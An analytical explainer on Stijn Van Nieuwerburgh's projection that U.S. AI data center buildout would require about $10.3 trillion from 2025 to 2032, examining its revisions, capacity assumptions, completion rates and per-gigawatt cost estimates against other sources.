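# Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection of U.S. AI infrastructure spending, 2025–2032

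## What the projection says and what it covers

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that the expansion of artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure he projects in the United States would require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. The money would go into data centers, power infrastructure and computing equipment. The expansion would add 183 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity by the end of 2032. Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, a Reuters report on the paper, put the capacity already installed at about 57 GW. The two figures probably overlap a little, since the 183 GW include facilities that opened in 2025 and 2026.

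These are the figures of the central case, the paper's main scenario, and the method behind them fits on one line:

share of GDP in a year = capacity built that year (GW) × cost of one GW that year ÷ GDP that year

A gigawatt of capacity cost about $41 billion in 2025. "Built" refers to work done, regardless of when a campus opens, so the $10.3 trillion includes money that developers spend by the end of 2032 on a campus that opens in 2034.

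### The author and the versions of the paper

Van Nieuwerburgh holds a chair in real estate at Columbia Business School and codirects its Paul Milstein Center for Real Estate. The paper reflects his field, and most of it concerns who owns the new data centers, who leases them and who lends against them. That discussion starts from the investment total, which he has revised twice.

Van Nieuwerburgh presented the work on March 19, 2026, in a Princeton webinar that the economist Markus Brunnermeier introduced (Markus' Academy, *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers*, 2026). In the March draft, dated the next day, he took 200 GW as the most that announced and planned projects could add. He multiplied that by the cost of a gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year. He did not subtract projects that developers might abandon or account for rising costs.

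Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the September 4 draft for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, a journal and twice-yearly conference of the Brookings Institution. The conference took place on September 24 and 25. This draft projects fewer gigawatts than the March draft but higher total spending, because it now assumes that the cost of a gigawatt rises by 4 percent a year and includes early spending on projects that finish after 2032.

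In October Van Nieuwerburgh reissued the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, with different numbers. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, reported them as 188 GW of capacity, nearly $9 trillion in spending and 3.2 percent of GDP. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) gives the same capacity and total spending.

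| Version | Date (2026) | New capacity | Investment over eight years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | March 20 | up to 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September paper | September 4 | 183 GW | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
| NBER version | October 5 | 188 GW | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

Between September and October, projected capacity rose while projected spending fell. The starting price did not change, since EconoTimes still gives $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt (MW) campus, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The remaining possible explanations are the timing of construction, the yearly rise in costs, and the treatment of projects that finish after 2032. Both versions also include an estimate of the yearly revenue that the finished data centers would have to earn, which depends only on capacity completed by 2032. That estimate fell from $3.725 trillion to $3.55 trillion,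 about 5 percent, while the investment total fell by roughly 13 percent (both percentages are calculated from the published figures). A cut in spending on projects that finish after 2032 would explain the larger fall in investment.

The September figures continued to appear after Van Nieuwerburgh revised them. Brookings' podcast page, *The $10 trillion question* (2026), gives $10.3 trillion and 3.63 percent, although EconoTimes dates the podcast interview to October 8, three days after the date on the NBER version. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the same figures. It appeared on November 12, three weeks after the outlet had reported the lower total. The $10.3 trillion figure comes from the September paper, and Van Nieuwerburgh's later figure is more than a trillion dollars smaller.

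Greenstein seems right to take the changes between drafts as a reason not to treat any one version as a forecast. All three totals start from the same price for the same campus, so an error in that price would affect all of them. The fact that they all lie between $8 trillion and a little over $10 trillion is therefore not reassuring.

### What an AI data center contains

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. Older ones stored files, hosted websites and ran business software. Their racks, the cabinets that hold the machines, often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, and ordinary airflow could cool them. The main component of an AI data center is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Van Nieuwerburgh bases the September estimate on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 142 kilowatts. Air cannot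 remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators increasingly run liquid directly to the chips. High-speed links connect the racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on one task, and storage systems supply the data. The site also needs its own substation and a high-voltage connection to the grid. Many existing data centers would need extensive refitting to hold such racks, which is one reason so much of the boom is new construction.

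The paper's reference facility is a 200 MW campus for training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it tends to happen closer to population centers because users notice delay. Cooling and other building systems use some of the campus's 200 MW. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the total power a facility draws divided by the power that reaches its IT equipment, meaning the chips, servers, racks, networking and storage. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus has 166.7 MW left for IT equipment, enough for about 1,170 of the Nvidia racks. That would be about 84,000 GPUs, a figure reconstructed here from 72 GPUs per rack. Running continuously, the campus would use about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

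### Why the unit is the gigawatt

A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, or five such campuses. It measures power, the rate at which a facility can draw electricity, and doesn't directly measure floor space or computing speed. The industry sizes projects this way because in many places a large, reliable supply of electricity is harder to find than land or network connections. Permits, transmission access and grid capacity can take several years to secure.

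Computing gets cheaper every few years, and in the podcast Aaron Klein of Brookings asked why data centers should not get cheaper too. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures data centers in megawatts, not in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. The exchange appears in the Chinese translation by 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. Better chips get more operations out of each watt, but a rack of the newest chips can still cost more than the rack it replaces. A gigawatt built in 2032 may therefore do far more computing than one built in 2025 and also cost more. The projection estimates how much electrical capacity developers will fill with machines and what that will cost, but not how much computing the country will have.

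### What the total includes

Van Nieuwerburgh counts the data center buildings, the extra power infrastructure they need, and the IT equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost. In the March draft, his examples of power infrastructure are substations, transmission upgrades and grid interconnection. He does not list power stations, so the total may leave out most of the cost of new generating plants, even though the new data centers would use about as much electricity as all American homes use now.

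The projection excludes the stock market value of AI companies. It also excludes the costs of running the business once the machines are in place, such as electricity, researchers' salaries and other expenses of developing a model. (Construction workers' wages are included in the price of the building.) AI companies' payments for rented computing are left out because they go to the owners of the machines, and the total already includes the purchase of those machines. The $3.7 trillion that often appears beside the $10.3 trillion in news reports is the yearly revenue that would give investors a 10 percent return once the new data centers are in mature operation, so it should not be added to the total.

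Hyperscalers, the large cloud and internet companies that run computing on the biggest scale, buy much of this equipment. The paper tracks five of them: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, rose from $96.8 billion in 2020 to $415.8 billion in 2025, according to a summary of the September paper on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*美国砸10万亿美元梭哈AI？*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will reach $800.5 billion in 2026. Their operating cash flow would be $707.1 billion, so for the first time they would spend more on these assets than their operations bring in.

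The hyperscalers' capital budgets only partly overlap with the $10.3 trillion projection. A company's reported capital expenditure includes every long-lived asset it buys, in any country and for any line of business. The projection covers only American data centers, but it counts them regardless of who pays, including developers, infrastructure funds and property companies that build for a hyperscaler to rent. Spread evenly, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year (our calculation). The five companies' 2026 spending equals a little over 60 percent of that, but not all of it goes into American AI data centers.

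### A requirement, and no sum of budgets

Van Nieuwerburgh based the $10.3 trillion projection on the pipeline, meaning all data center projects that are under construction, planned or announced but not yet operating. He applied a completion rate, the share of that capacity he assumes developers will finish, and then priced the result. The figure is not a sum of companies' spending promises, and nobody has committed that amount. He words the claim conditionally in the abstract, writing that a buildout of this size "would require" investment of this size.

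Companies have signed contracts for much less than $10.3 trillion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have about $2.4 trillion of future obligations that do not yet appear on their balance sheets, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by 虎嗅网. These include $904 billion for leases and $1.52 trillion for purchases, mostly of chips. The comparison with the projection is rough because the contracts vary in length and may not all be for American sites, and the count excludes Oracle and the independent developers. Still, it suggests that much of the projected spending is not yet under contract.

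Greenstein, in his commentary for the Technology Policy Institute, distinguishes more sharply between a scenario and a forecast. A scenario is what would follow from a set of assumptions, while a forecast is what is likely to happen once prices, shortages and politics have had their effect, with probabilities attached to several outcomes. He calls the $10.3 trillion projection and its successor scenarios. The paper's structure supports this, since the capacity path is in an appendix and serves as the input to a study of finance. Van Nieuwerburgh is less strict about the distinction. In the podcast he called 3.6 percent of GDP his central estimate, and Schneider reports that he regards the 183 GW as conservative. He evidently thinks the scenario is likely, though the method alone cannot show that.

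### What the number is for

Van Nieuwerburgh uses the projection to support an argument about debt. Spending on this scale exceeds what the hyperscalers' business brings in, so they turn to leases, joint ventures, private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies that own a project and borrow against it). Debt builds up around the data center, but little of it appears in the accounts of the company that uses it. At Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, a joint venture has $27 billion of debt and about $30 billion of assets.

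The page that presents the paper, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), refers to "debt structures that mask real risk", and the Reuters headline refers to "systemic risks". Van Nieuwerburgh is more guarded. He wrote, in a passage Schneider quotes, that these developments "do not imply that financial distress is imminent", because strong demand for AI could generate the income to support the debt. In the podcast, 许 reports, he stopped short of calling the boom a bubble and thought it too early to call the risk systemic.

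## How planned projects become 183 gigawatts

Van Nieuwerburgh reached 183 GW by starting with a list of planned projects and excluding the capacity he assumed developers would abandon or finish after 2032. According to EconoTimes, he projected that 182.8 GW would open from 2025 through 2032, 117.2 GW would open later, and developers would never complete the remaining 226.9 GW.

Together the three amounts imply a pipeline of about 527 GW. That total and the shares below are reconstructions from the reported figures.

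| Outcome | Capacity (GW) | Share of pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opens in 2025–2032 | 182.8 | 35% |
| Opens after 2032 | 117.2 | 22% |
| Never completed | 226.9 | 43% |
| Total | 526.9 | 100% |

Developers would therefore finish 57 percent of the capacity at some point, and 35 percent by the end of 2032. The count begins in January 2025, so the 527 GW must include some data centers that have already opened.

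In his introduction to the September paper, Van Nieuwerburgh also gives 183 GW, but he puts the later group at 118 GW. Since 117.2 would round to 117, he may have written the introduction from a slightly different run of the model. The discrepancy is less than a gigawatt and changes neither percentage. The figure for abandoned capacity comes from EconoTimes' account. The two groups he expects developers to finish, 182.8 and 117.2, add up to 300.0 GW. This could be chance, or he may have adjusted the completion rates to reach a round total, in which case the decimals overstate the method's precision.

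### Where the list of projects comes from

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh took his capacity figures from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory in Colorado. The laboratory maps American data centers that are operating, under construction or planned by combining commercial listings, such as Baxtel's, with maps of transmission lines and fiber-optic networks. The grid and fiber maps show whether a site is near the infrastructure it needs, but not whether the developer has a power contract, a tenant or a loan.

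He seems to have changed his source since then. Greenstein wrote that the capacity scenario in the October version was based on information about thousands of planned and actual projects from a reputable consulting firm that tracks the industry. He did not name the firm in that piece. The September paper probably uses the same data, since its capacity figure is only 5 GW lower.

The choice of source matters because trackers check their entries differently. Goldman Sachs uses schedules from Aterio, a data company that follows individual facilities through permits, official construction announcements, and satellite images. A recent satellite image shows whether a builder has broken ground, while a list compiled from press releases may show little more than what the developer hopes to do.

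### Abandonment and delay

To turn a list of planned projects into a projection, an economist has to estimate how many projects developers will abandon and how long the rest will take. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), a Federal Reserve Board paper, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues forecast total investment from records of individual projects, using abandonment rates, the time from plan to start of construction, and the time from start to completion. Van Nieuwerburgh cited the paper in the March draft.

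In the September split, developers abandon 227 GW of projects, and delays determine how much of the other 300 GW they finish by the end of 2032. Both abandonment and delay should depend on how far along a project is. A developer who has poured the foundations and ordered the transformers loses a great deal by stopping, while one who has only made an announcement may not yet own the land. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, warns that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center. At that pace, a developer who buys a site in 2029 would open in 2033 at the earliest.

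Neither EconoTimes nor Greenstein reports the completion rate or delay that Van Nieuwerburgh assigned to each stage. The three totals aren't enough to work them out, because many combinations of rates would produce the same split, but the totals do limit what the rates can be.

If developers finish all 36 GW that the March draft lists as under construction, and Goldman Sachs is right that another 8.5 GW opened in 2025, those projects will supply 44.5 GW by 2032. The remaining 138 GW, about three-quarters of the projected capacity, would have to come from projects that were not yet under construction in March 2026. Developers would need to finish 29 percent of all planned capacity in that category by 2032 and 53 percent eventually. These estimates are approximate because they combine figures from different trackers, but they indicate that the 183 GW depends mostly on projects at the earliest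 stages, which are the hardest to predict.

Even projects close to completion often run late. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72 percent of the data centers due to open within the next four quarters did so on time, and that projects with later opening dates were less likely to stay on schedule. This supports a large allowance for delay, but the 72 percent isn't directly comparable to the 57 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to finish, because his figure includes late completions.

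According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), the first 1.2 GW of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should have been finished in March 2026 but may not have full power until the middle of 2027. The partners in the project, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe, also planned to add nearly another gigawatt, but that expansion fell through even though they had drawn up the papers and secured the financing. If the first part opens as now expected, they will have built a little over half of what they once planned there, more than a year late. One campus is not enough to estimate a national completion rate, but many announced projects lack the well-known customer and financing that Abilene had.

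### How fast developers would have to build

The published accounts of the model do not give its year-by-year path either. Adding 182.8 GW over eight years means an average of 22.9 GW a year. According to Goldman Sachs, whose figures appear to be for the United States, developers added 6.4 GW in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, and have scheduled 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. Annual additions would have to rise well above the 2025 level, but the timing of the increase could vary widely.

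The table gives two reconstructed paths, neither taken from the paper. In the steady-growth path, capacity additions start at 8.5 GW and rise by the same percentage every year. In the early-jump path, developers deliver 72 percent of the capacity due in 2026 and 2027, then build at a constant rate.

| Year | Steady growth (GW) | Early jump (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2026 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
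| 2027 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| 2028 | 17.5 | 27.7 |
| 2029 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| 2030 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| 2031 | 36.0 | 27.7 |
| 2032 | 45.8 | 27.7 |
| Total (rounded) | 183 | 183 |

With steady growth, the capacity developers add each year would have to rise by about 27 percent annually. That is less than the 33 percent increase from 2024 to 2025, but it would have to continue for seven more years, until developers open more than five times as much capacity in one year as they did in 2025. On the early-jump path, they would nearly triple their additions in 2027 and then only have to maintain that rate.

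The two paths end at the same capacity but would not cost the same, because Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a gigawatt becomes more expensive each year. A one-year delay to every opening would push 45.8 GW out of the period on the steady-growth path, but only 27.7 GW on the early-jump path.

### What changed between March and September

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that American capacity could grow "by as much as 200 gigawatts" from 2026 to 2032. He compared this with about 50 GW installed and 36 GW under construction.

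In September he replaced this 200 GW ceiling with the 183 GW he expected developers to complete. Unlike the ceiling, the new figure includes the 8.5 GW that opened in 2025. Without that capacity, it is about 174 GW, 13 percent below the ceiling.

By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was working from an implied pipeline of about 527 GW, more than two and a half times the March ceiling, and he excluded 65 percent of it from the period to 2032. He therefore did more than apply a small discount to his March list. Developers announced more projects in the intervening months, and the new data source may include projects that the laboratory missed. The March figure may also have already left out projects with opening dates after 2032. The available figures do not show how much each of these contributed to the increase.

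The closeness of the 200 GW and 183 GW estimates is weak evidence that either is right. Van Nieuwerburgh reached them from very different starting totals, and the second is sensitive to the new completion rates. A change of one percentage point in the share of the pipeline that developers finish by 2032 moves the result by 5.3 GW, which is about the size of the October revision to 188 GW.

The early spending that Van Nieuwerburgh added to the investment total in September goes to the 117 GW that would open after 2032.

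### The installed base

Schneider reported 57 GW as installed in September 2026, 7 GW more than the figure in the March draft. That increase is plausible for six months, since it is about half of the 13.6 GW that Goldman Sachs lists for all of 2026. The change of data source may also explain some of it.

Adding 183 GW to 57 GW gives 240 GW, but this double-counts the facilities that opened between January 2025 and September 2026. If those facilities total 15 to 20 GW, capacity at the end of 2032 would be roughly 220 to 225 GW before any closures, nearly four times the present level. This is somewhat above the 207 GW of U.S. demand that the energy research firm BNEF expects in 2033, as Walton (2026) reports in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033*.

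### Speculative and duplicate projects

A completion rate can correct for ordinary project failures, but entries that never represented separate projects are harder to correct for. A company that wants to build a one-gigawatt data center may ask utilities for power at three possible sites, then build where it gets the best offer. If a tracker lists all three sites, it counts three gigawatts of planned construction instead of one. Removing repeated addresses would not fix this, because each site has a different address.

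techyes' *Ai electricity demand inflated forecast report* raises the possibility of such "double or triple counting" in forecasts of electricity demand. It also describes speculators who request power before they have capital or customers, in the hope of selling the project on. The page is a weak source, and it concerns utilities' forecasts rather than the list Van Nieuwerburgh used. The mechanism is credible all the same. It would matter most if he took his completion rates from earlier years, when fewer speculators were in the market, because those rates would then be too high for the present list.

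The evidence on who is behind the projects is better. BNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were responsible for 52 of the 100 largest projects announced in the United States. According to the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, the consultancy Aurora Energy Research tracks 277 GW of planned capacity, of which newcomers account for 145 GW. Operators whose plans are less than ten times their existing capacity account for 81 GW, and companies that plan to grow between tenfold and five-hundredfold account for the other 51 GW.

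Newcomers can still succeed, and one with a good site can bring in an experienced partner or sell to one. The 57 percent completion rate also allows for many failures. If newcomers hold the same share of Van Nieuwerburgh's pipeline as of Aurora's, and all other developers finish 80 percent of their capacity, newcomers would need to finish only about 36 percent of theirs for the overall rate to reach 57 percent. This calculation is a reconstruction, and the 80 percent was chosen for illustration.

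Aurora's 277 GW total is more troubling for the projection than the breakdown of that total. It is just over half of the 527 GW pipeline and less than the 300 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to finish. The two lists may have different dates and inclusion criteria, and Aurora's may leave out projects already under construction. But if developers completed 57 percent of Aurora's list, they would finish about 158 GW, including everything that opens after 2032. The size of the list therefore matters as much as the completion rate, and trackers disagree about the size.

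### Projects built in phases

Developers usually announce a large campus at its full planned size and build it in stages. SemiAnalysis gives the example of Data City, which Energy Abundance presented as a 5 GW campus. Only 300 MW, or 6 percent, was due to open in 2026. An analyst who listed the whole campus under 2026 would include 4.7 GW that the developer had not promised for that year. At $41 billion a gigawatt, that would put $193 billion of investment in the wrong year.

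SemiAnalysis finds that multi-gigawatt flagship projects are often at a very early stage, and that some developers have not ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times. A careful tracker would give each phase its own date and status, listing the first building as under construction and the rest as planned. Otherwise, the high completion rate for a building under construction could be applied to the entire campus. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Van Nieuwerburgh's data separate phases this way. The choice could affect both the number of gigawatts and their timing.

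### Data centers that are not for AI

The project lists cover data centers of every kind, but the $41 billion price is for a gigawatt of AI campus. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh applied that price to all 200 GW. In the abstract of the September paper, he again gives the cost of an AI campus alongside the full 183 GW, with no separate price for ordinary data centers.

Some of the new capacity will surely be used for things other than AI. BNEF expects AI training and inference to take up more than half of American data center capacity, followed by colocation, in which an operator rents space to companies that install their own machines. Most existing data centers date from before the AI boom, so AI's share of new capacity should be higher than its share of the total. BNEF's figures add up to 195 GW in 2035. If AI used just over half of that and almost none of the 57 GW now installed, it would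 account for about 70 percent of the additions. This estimate is rough, and some colocation tenants will also run AI.

The effect on cost comes mainly from IT equipment, which makes up $28 billion of the $41 billion per gigawatt in the March draft. Ordinary servers also cost money, so for every 10 GW that turned out to be ordinary data centers, cheaper equipment would lower the total by less than $280 billion at 2025 prices. Simpler cooling and lighter electrical systems might save a little more. If close to a third of the 183 GW were for uses other than AI, the projection could be more than a trillion dollars too high, although developers may well upgrade some of those projects for AI before they open.

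### Whether 183 gigawatts is a conservative estimate

Schneider's article gives no reason for calling the 183 GW conservative. Van Nieuwerburgh may have meant that he had excluded 43 percent of the pipeline and moved another 22 percent beyond 2032. He may also have been thinking of projects that developers have yet to announce, some of which could open before 2033.

The 183 GW figure is cautious compared with everything developers say they will build, but it looks much less cautious given what they have built so far. To reach it, they would have to add an average of about 25 GW a year from 2026 through 2032, nearly three times what they added in 2025, while competing for limited power and waiting for permits.

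## How the paper prices a gigawatt at $41 billion

Van Nieuwerburgh converts capacity into dollars by scaling up the cost of his 200 MW reference campus. The campus amounts in the table below come from his paper, and the other two columns are reconstructed from them.

| Component | 200 MW campus | Per megawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center building | $2.2 billion | $11 million | 27% |
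| Added power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 million | 5% |
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 million | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 million | 100% |

The third column also gives the cost of a gigawatt in billions of dollars, since a million dollars per megawatt equals a billion dollars per gigawatt. The building line includes cooling and electrical machinery, and the equipment line covers one set of machines, with no replacements.

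All three amounts are the same in the March draft and the September paper. Van Nieuwerburgh changed only his explanation of the largest one.

### Two routes to $5.6 billion of equipment

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that about 70 percent of the campus's capacity would serve GPU-based training, and that equipment for it cost about $40 million per megawatt:

200 MW × 0.70 × $40 million = $5.6 billion

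His slides, which Columbia Business School hosts, divide that sum further. GPU servers, including the memory attached to the chips, account for 70 percent, networking for 15 percent, storage for 7 percent, racks and their assembly for 5 percent, and ordinary processors and control machines for 3 percent. The GPU servers would cost $3.9 billion, 50 percent more than the building and its power infrastructure combined.

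In September he started instead from the 166.7 MW that a PUE of 1.2 leaves for IT equipment, enough for about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, and priced the racks:

1,170 racks × $4 million ≈ $4.7 billion

Networking and other equipment outside the racks must account for the remaining $0.9 billion or so (a reconstruction).

The March and September calculations both total $5.6 billion, but they use different inputs. The September calculation has 19 percent more power going to IT equipment, at an average of $33.6 million per megawatt instead of $40 million, and the two differences cancel. The rack counts are further apart. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought of a 200 MW campus as roughly 2,000 racks. Dividing $5.6 billion by each count gives $2.8 million of equipment per rack in March and $4.8 million in September. Two independent estimates would be unlikely to match to the nearest $100 million.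 More likely, he kept the $5.6 billion and used the rack arithmetic to account for it, with the equipment outside the racks making up the difference.

The rack arithmetic shows that $5.6 billion is a plausible price for a campus full of current Nvidia machines. The $4 million rack price matches the figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for a rack of 72 chips in an interview summarized in Podcast Digest's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Building the Dynamo of the Intelligence Age*. The research firm Bernstein put the computing hardware in a GB200 rack, the model before the GB300, at $3.4 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. At that price, with everything else unchanged, the campus would cost about $7.5 billion and a gigawatt about $37.5 billion.

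The paper's power budget has a small error. At 142 kilowatts each, 1,170 racks draw 166.1 MW, which leaves about half a megawatt for $0.9 billion of other equipment that also needs electricity. The paper's figures imply that racks draw 83 percent of the campus's power, but a more recent Bernstein analysis, reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, puts their share at about 78 percent. On Bernstein's share, the campus would hold about 1,100 racks and cost roughly $0.3 billion less. However, the paper may also allow too much power for overhead. Epoch AI, a research organization that models the cost of AI data centers, uses a PUE of 1.14 instead of 1.2, based on estimates from Lawrence Berkeley Lab. That would make room for about 60 more racks and add about $0.25 billion. The two corrections each change the price of the campus by 3 or 4 percent, in opposite directions, so the price of a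 rack matters much more than the number of racks.

### The building, and Hyperion as a check

Excluding IT equipment, the campus costs $13 million per megawatt, with $11 million for the building and $2 million for power infrastructure. These costs are easier to check than the cost of the IT equipment, because builders have long experience pricing them.

CRA's *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025) puts the capital cost of a hyperscale data center at about $12 million per megawatt, which is too low to include AI chips. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, gives $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell of a data center suited to AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million is the midpoint of that range. Bernstein's estimate is higher, at about $15 million per megawatt for land, buildings, and mechanical and electrical equipment.

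Meta's Hyperion campus is a real project for comparison. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh described it as having about 2.0 GW of capacity and a total investment of around $30 billion, or $15 million per megawatt.

The $30 billion for Hyperion probably covers the campus but not its computers. At the paper's prices, a finished 2 GW campus would cost $82 billion, including $56 billion of IT equipment. But it would be circular to use those prices to decide what the $30 billion covers and then use the $30 billion to check the prices. Low outside estimates lead to the same conclusion. Cleary Gottlieb's cheapest data center with its GPUs and servers installed costs $21 million per megawatt, or $42 billion for a campus of Hyperion's size. Hyperion's financing is also consistent with this reading. Van Nieuwerburgh observed in March that hyperscalers pay for most IT equipment with their own money,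 while outside lenders finance buildings and power, and lenders have put up about nine-tenths of the money for Hyperion.

On that reading, Hyperion costs about 15 percent more per megawatt than the equivalent part of the model campus. Raising Van Nieuwerburgh's figure from $13 million to $15 million per megawatt would add $2 billion, or 5 percent, to the price of a gigawatt.

The gap could disappear, depending on what Hyperion's 2 GW measures. If it is the power that reaches the IT equipment, the whole site would draw 2.4 GW at a PUE of 1.2, and the cost would fall to $12.5 million per megawatt. Hyperion is also a single project, and its final cost may exceed the planned $30 billion. Together, the Hyperion and Bernstein figures suggest that the paper's allowance for buildings and power is about right or slightly low, though the larger disagreements are about the machines.

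### Outside estimates of a full gigawatt

Huang's estimates of the cost per gigawatt are the highest in circulation, and they have varied. Nvidia gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion on a 2025 earnings call. In early 2026, the Reuters column *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reported his estimate as $60 billion to $80 billion and noted that it was higher than most. He said about $50 billion in Berlin on October 21, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*.

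Bernstein's estimates started much lower and have risen. The firm gave $35 billion in November 2025, and the Reuters column used $36 billion. By June 2026 Bernstein put a gigawatt of Blackwell machines, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, at $40.5 billion. It put a gigawatt of the next generation, Vera Rubin, at about $47.3 billion.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | What it covers |
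|---|---|---|
| Cleary Gottlieb | $21–31 billion | Building, GPUs and servers |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion | GB200 computing hardware and physical infrastructure |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Blackwell | $40.5 billion | Complete data center |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2025 price | $41 billion | Building, grid connection, GB300 racks and other IT equipment |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Vera Rubin | $47.3 billion | Racks with networking and storage; land, buildings, mechanical and electrical equipment |
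| Huang, October 2026 | about $50 billion | Site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling |
| Huang, reported early 2026 | $60–80 billion | A campus with thousands of server racks, without wider grid upgrades |

Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, gives another estimate of $47 billion. In Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, that figure rests on 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Bernstein uses the same rack count and price, so the two are almost certainly the same estimate.

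Much of the spread comes from comparing different machines. Bernstein's November estimate implies about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, nearly the same as the paper's count. The firm allowed $3.4 million for hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure per rack, which comes to about $20 billion for computing hardware and $15 billion for the site per gigawatt. The paper's figures are $28 billion and $13 billion. Bernstein was pricing an older rack, and its hardware figure may leave out some networking and storage. Its later figure for Blackwell is within 2 percent of the paper's.

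Epoch AI's model also uses GB200 racks and also implies a lower price. Epoch puts the yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, including electricity and other running costs. It converts purchases into yearly costs by multiplying the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the facility by 0.13, factors that reflect how long each lasts and the cost of capital. Applying these factors to the paper's prices gives about $10.1 million a year per megawatt of IT power for capital alone. Subtracting roughly $0.6 million of electricity from Epoch's total leaves at most $7.9 million for capital. This reconstruction implies that Epoch's equipment and buildings cost at least a fifth less than Van Nieuwerburgh's, assuming that the split between equipment and building is about the same in both.

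Epoch also defines its gigawatt as power for the IT equipment, while the paper counts all the power the facility draws. At a PUE of 1.2, the paper's campus would cost $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If Huang meant IT power in Berlin, his $50 billion and Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion would be nearly the same estimate.

Neither that nor the cost of the grid can explain an estimate of $60 billion to $80 billion. According to the Reuters column, the per-gigawatt estimates it cites exclude the cost of strengthening old utility networks, while Van Nieuwerburgh includes $2 billion per gigawatt for the grid connection. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later generations of chips, which cost more per rack. Huang also sells the most expensive item in a data center, and a high estimate makes his market look bigger. His recent $50 billion estimate is more specific about what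 it covers, so it deserves more weight than the older range.

At the low end, Cleary Gottlieb's figures leave only $13 million to $17 million per megawatt for GPUs and servers, about half the paper's estimate. That could pay for older or less densely packed machines, but not for a campus full of GB300 racks. At $4 million each, the racks alone cost about $23 million per megawatt.

The $41 billion figure is a reasonable price for a one-gigawatt data center full of Nvidia's leading 2025 racks. It could be too high or too low for a gigawatt built in 2030, depending on how prices change.

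### The 4 percent escalator

In the podcast, 许 reports, Van Nieuwerburgh explained that the 4 percent yearly rise starts from the 2025 cost, after Klein had taken the cost to be roughly constant. The yearly figures follow by compounding and are reconstructions:

| Year | Cost per GW ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 41.0 |
| 2026 | 42.6 |
| 2027 | 44.3 |
| 2028 | 46.1 |
| 2029 | 48.0 |
| 2030 | 49.9 |
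| 2031 | 51.9 |
| 2032 | 54.0 |

By 2032 the 200 MW campus would cost $10.8 billion. These are nominal dollars, so part of the increase is inflation. The real cost of a gigawatt would rise by about 1 percent a year if general inflation were 3 percent, or by about 2 percent if inflation were 2 percent. At this rate, a gigawatt would not cost Huang's $60 billion until 2035.

Van Nieuwerburgh applies the 4 percent annual increase to the whole cost, including equipment. That is an ordinary assumption for buildings, because wages and material costs tend to rise with other prices, but it is harder to defend for equipment on those grounds. If only the building and power infrastructure rose by 4 percent a year and the equipment stayed at $28 billion, a gigawatt would cost about $45 billion in 2032.

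Bernstein's two June figures give some evidence on equipment. They imply that a gigawatt costs 17 percent more with Nvidia's Vera Rubin than with the earlier Blackwell generation. Bernstein expects Vera Rubin to ship in large volumes in 2027. If the generations are two years apart, the increase is about 8 percent a year, twice the paper's rate.

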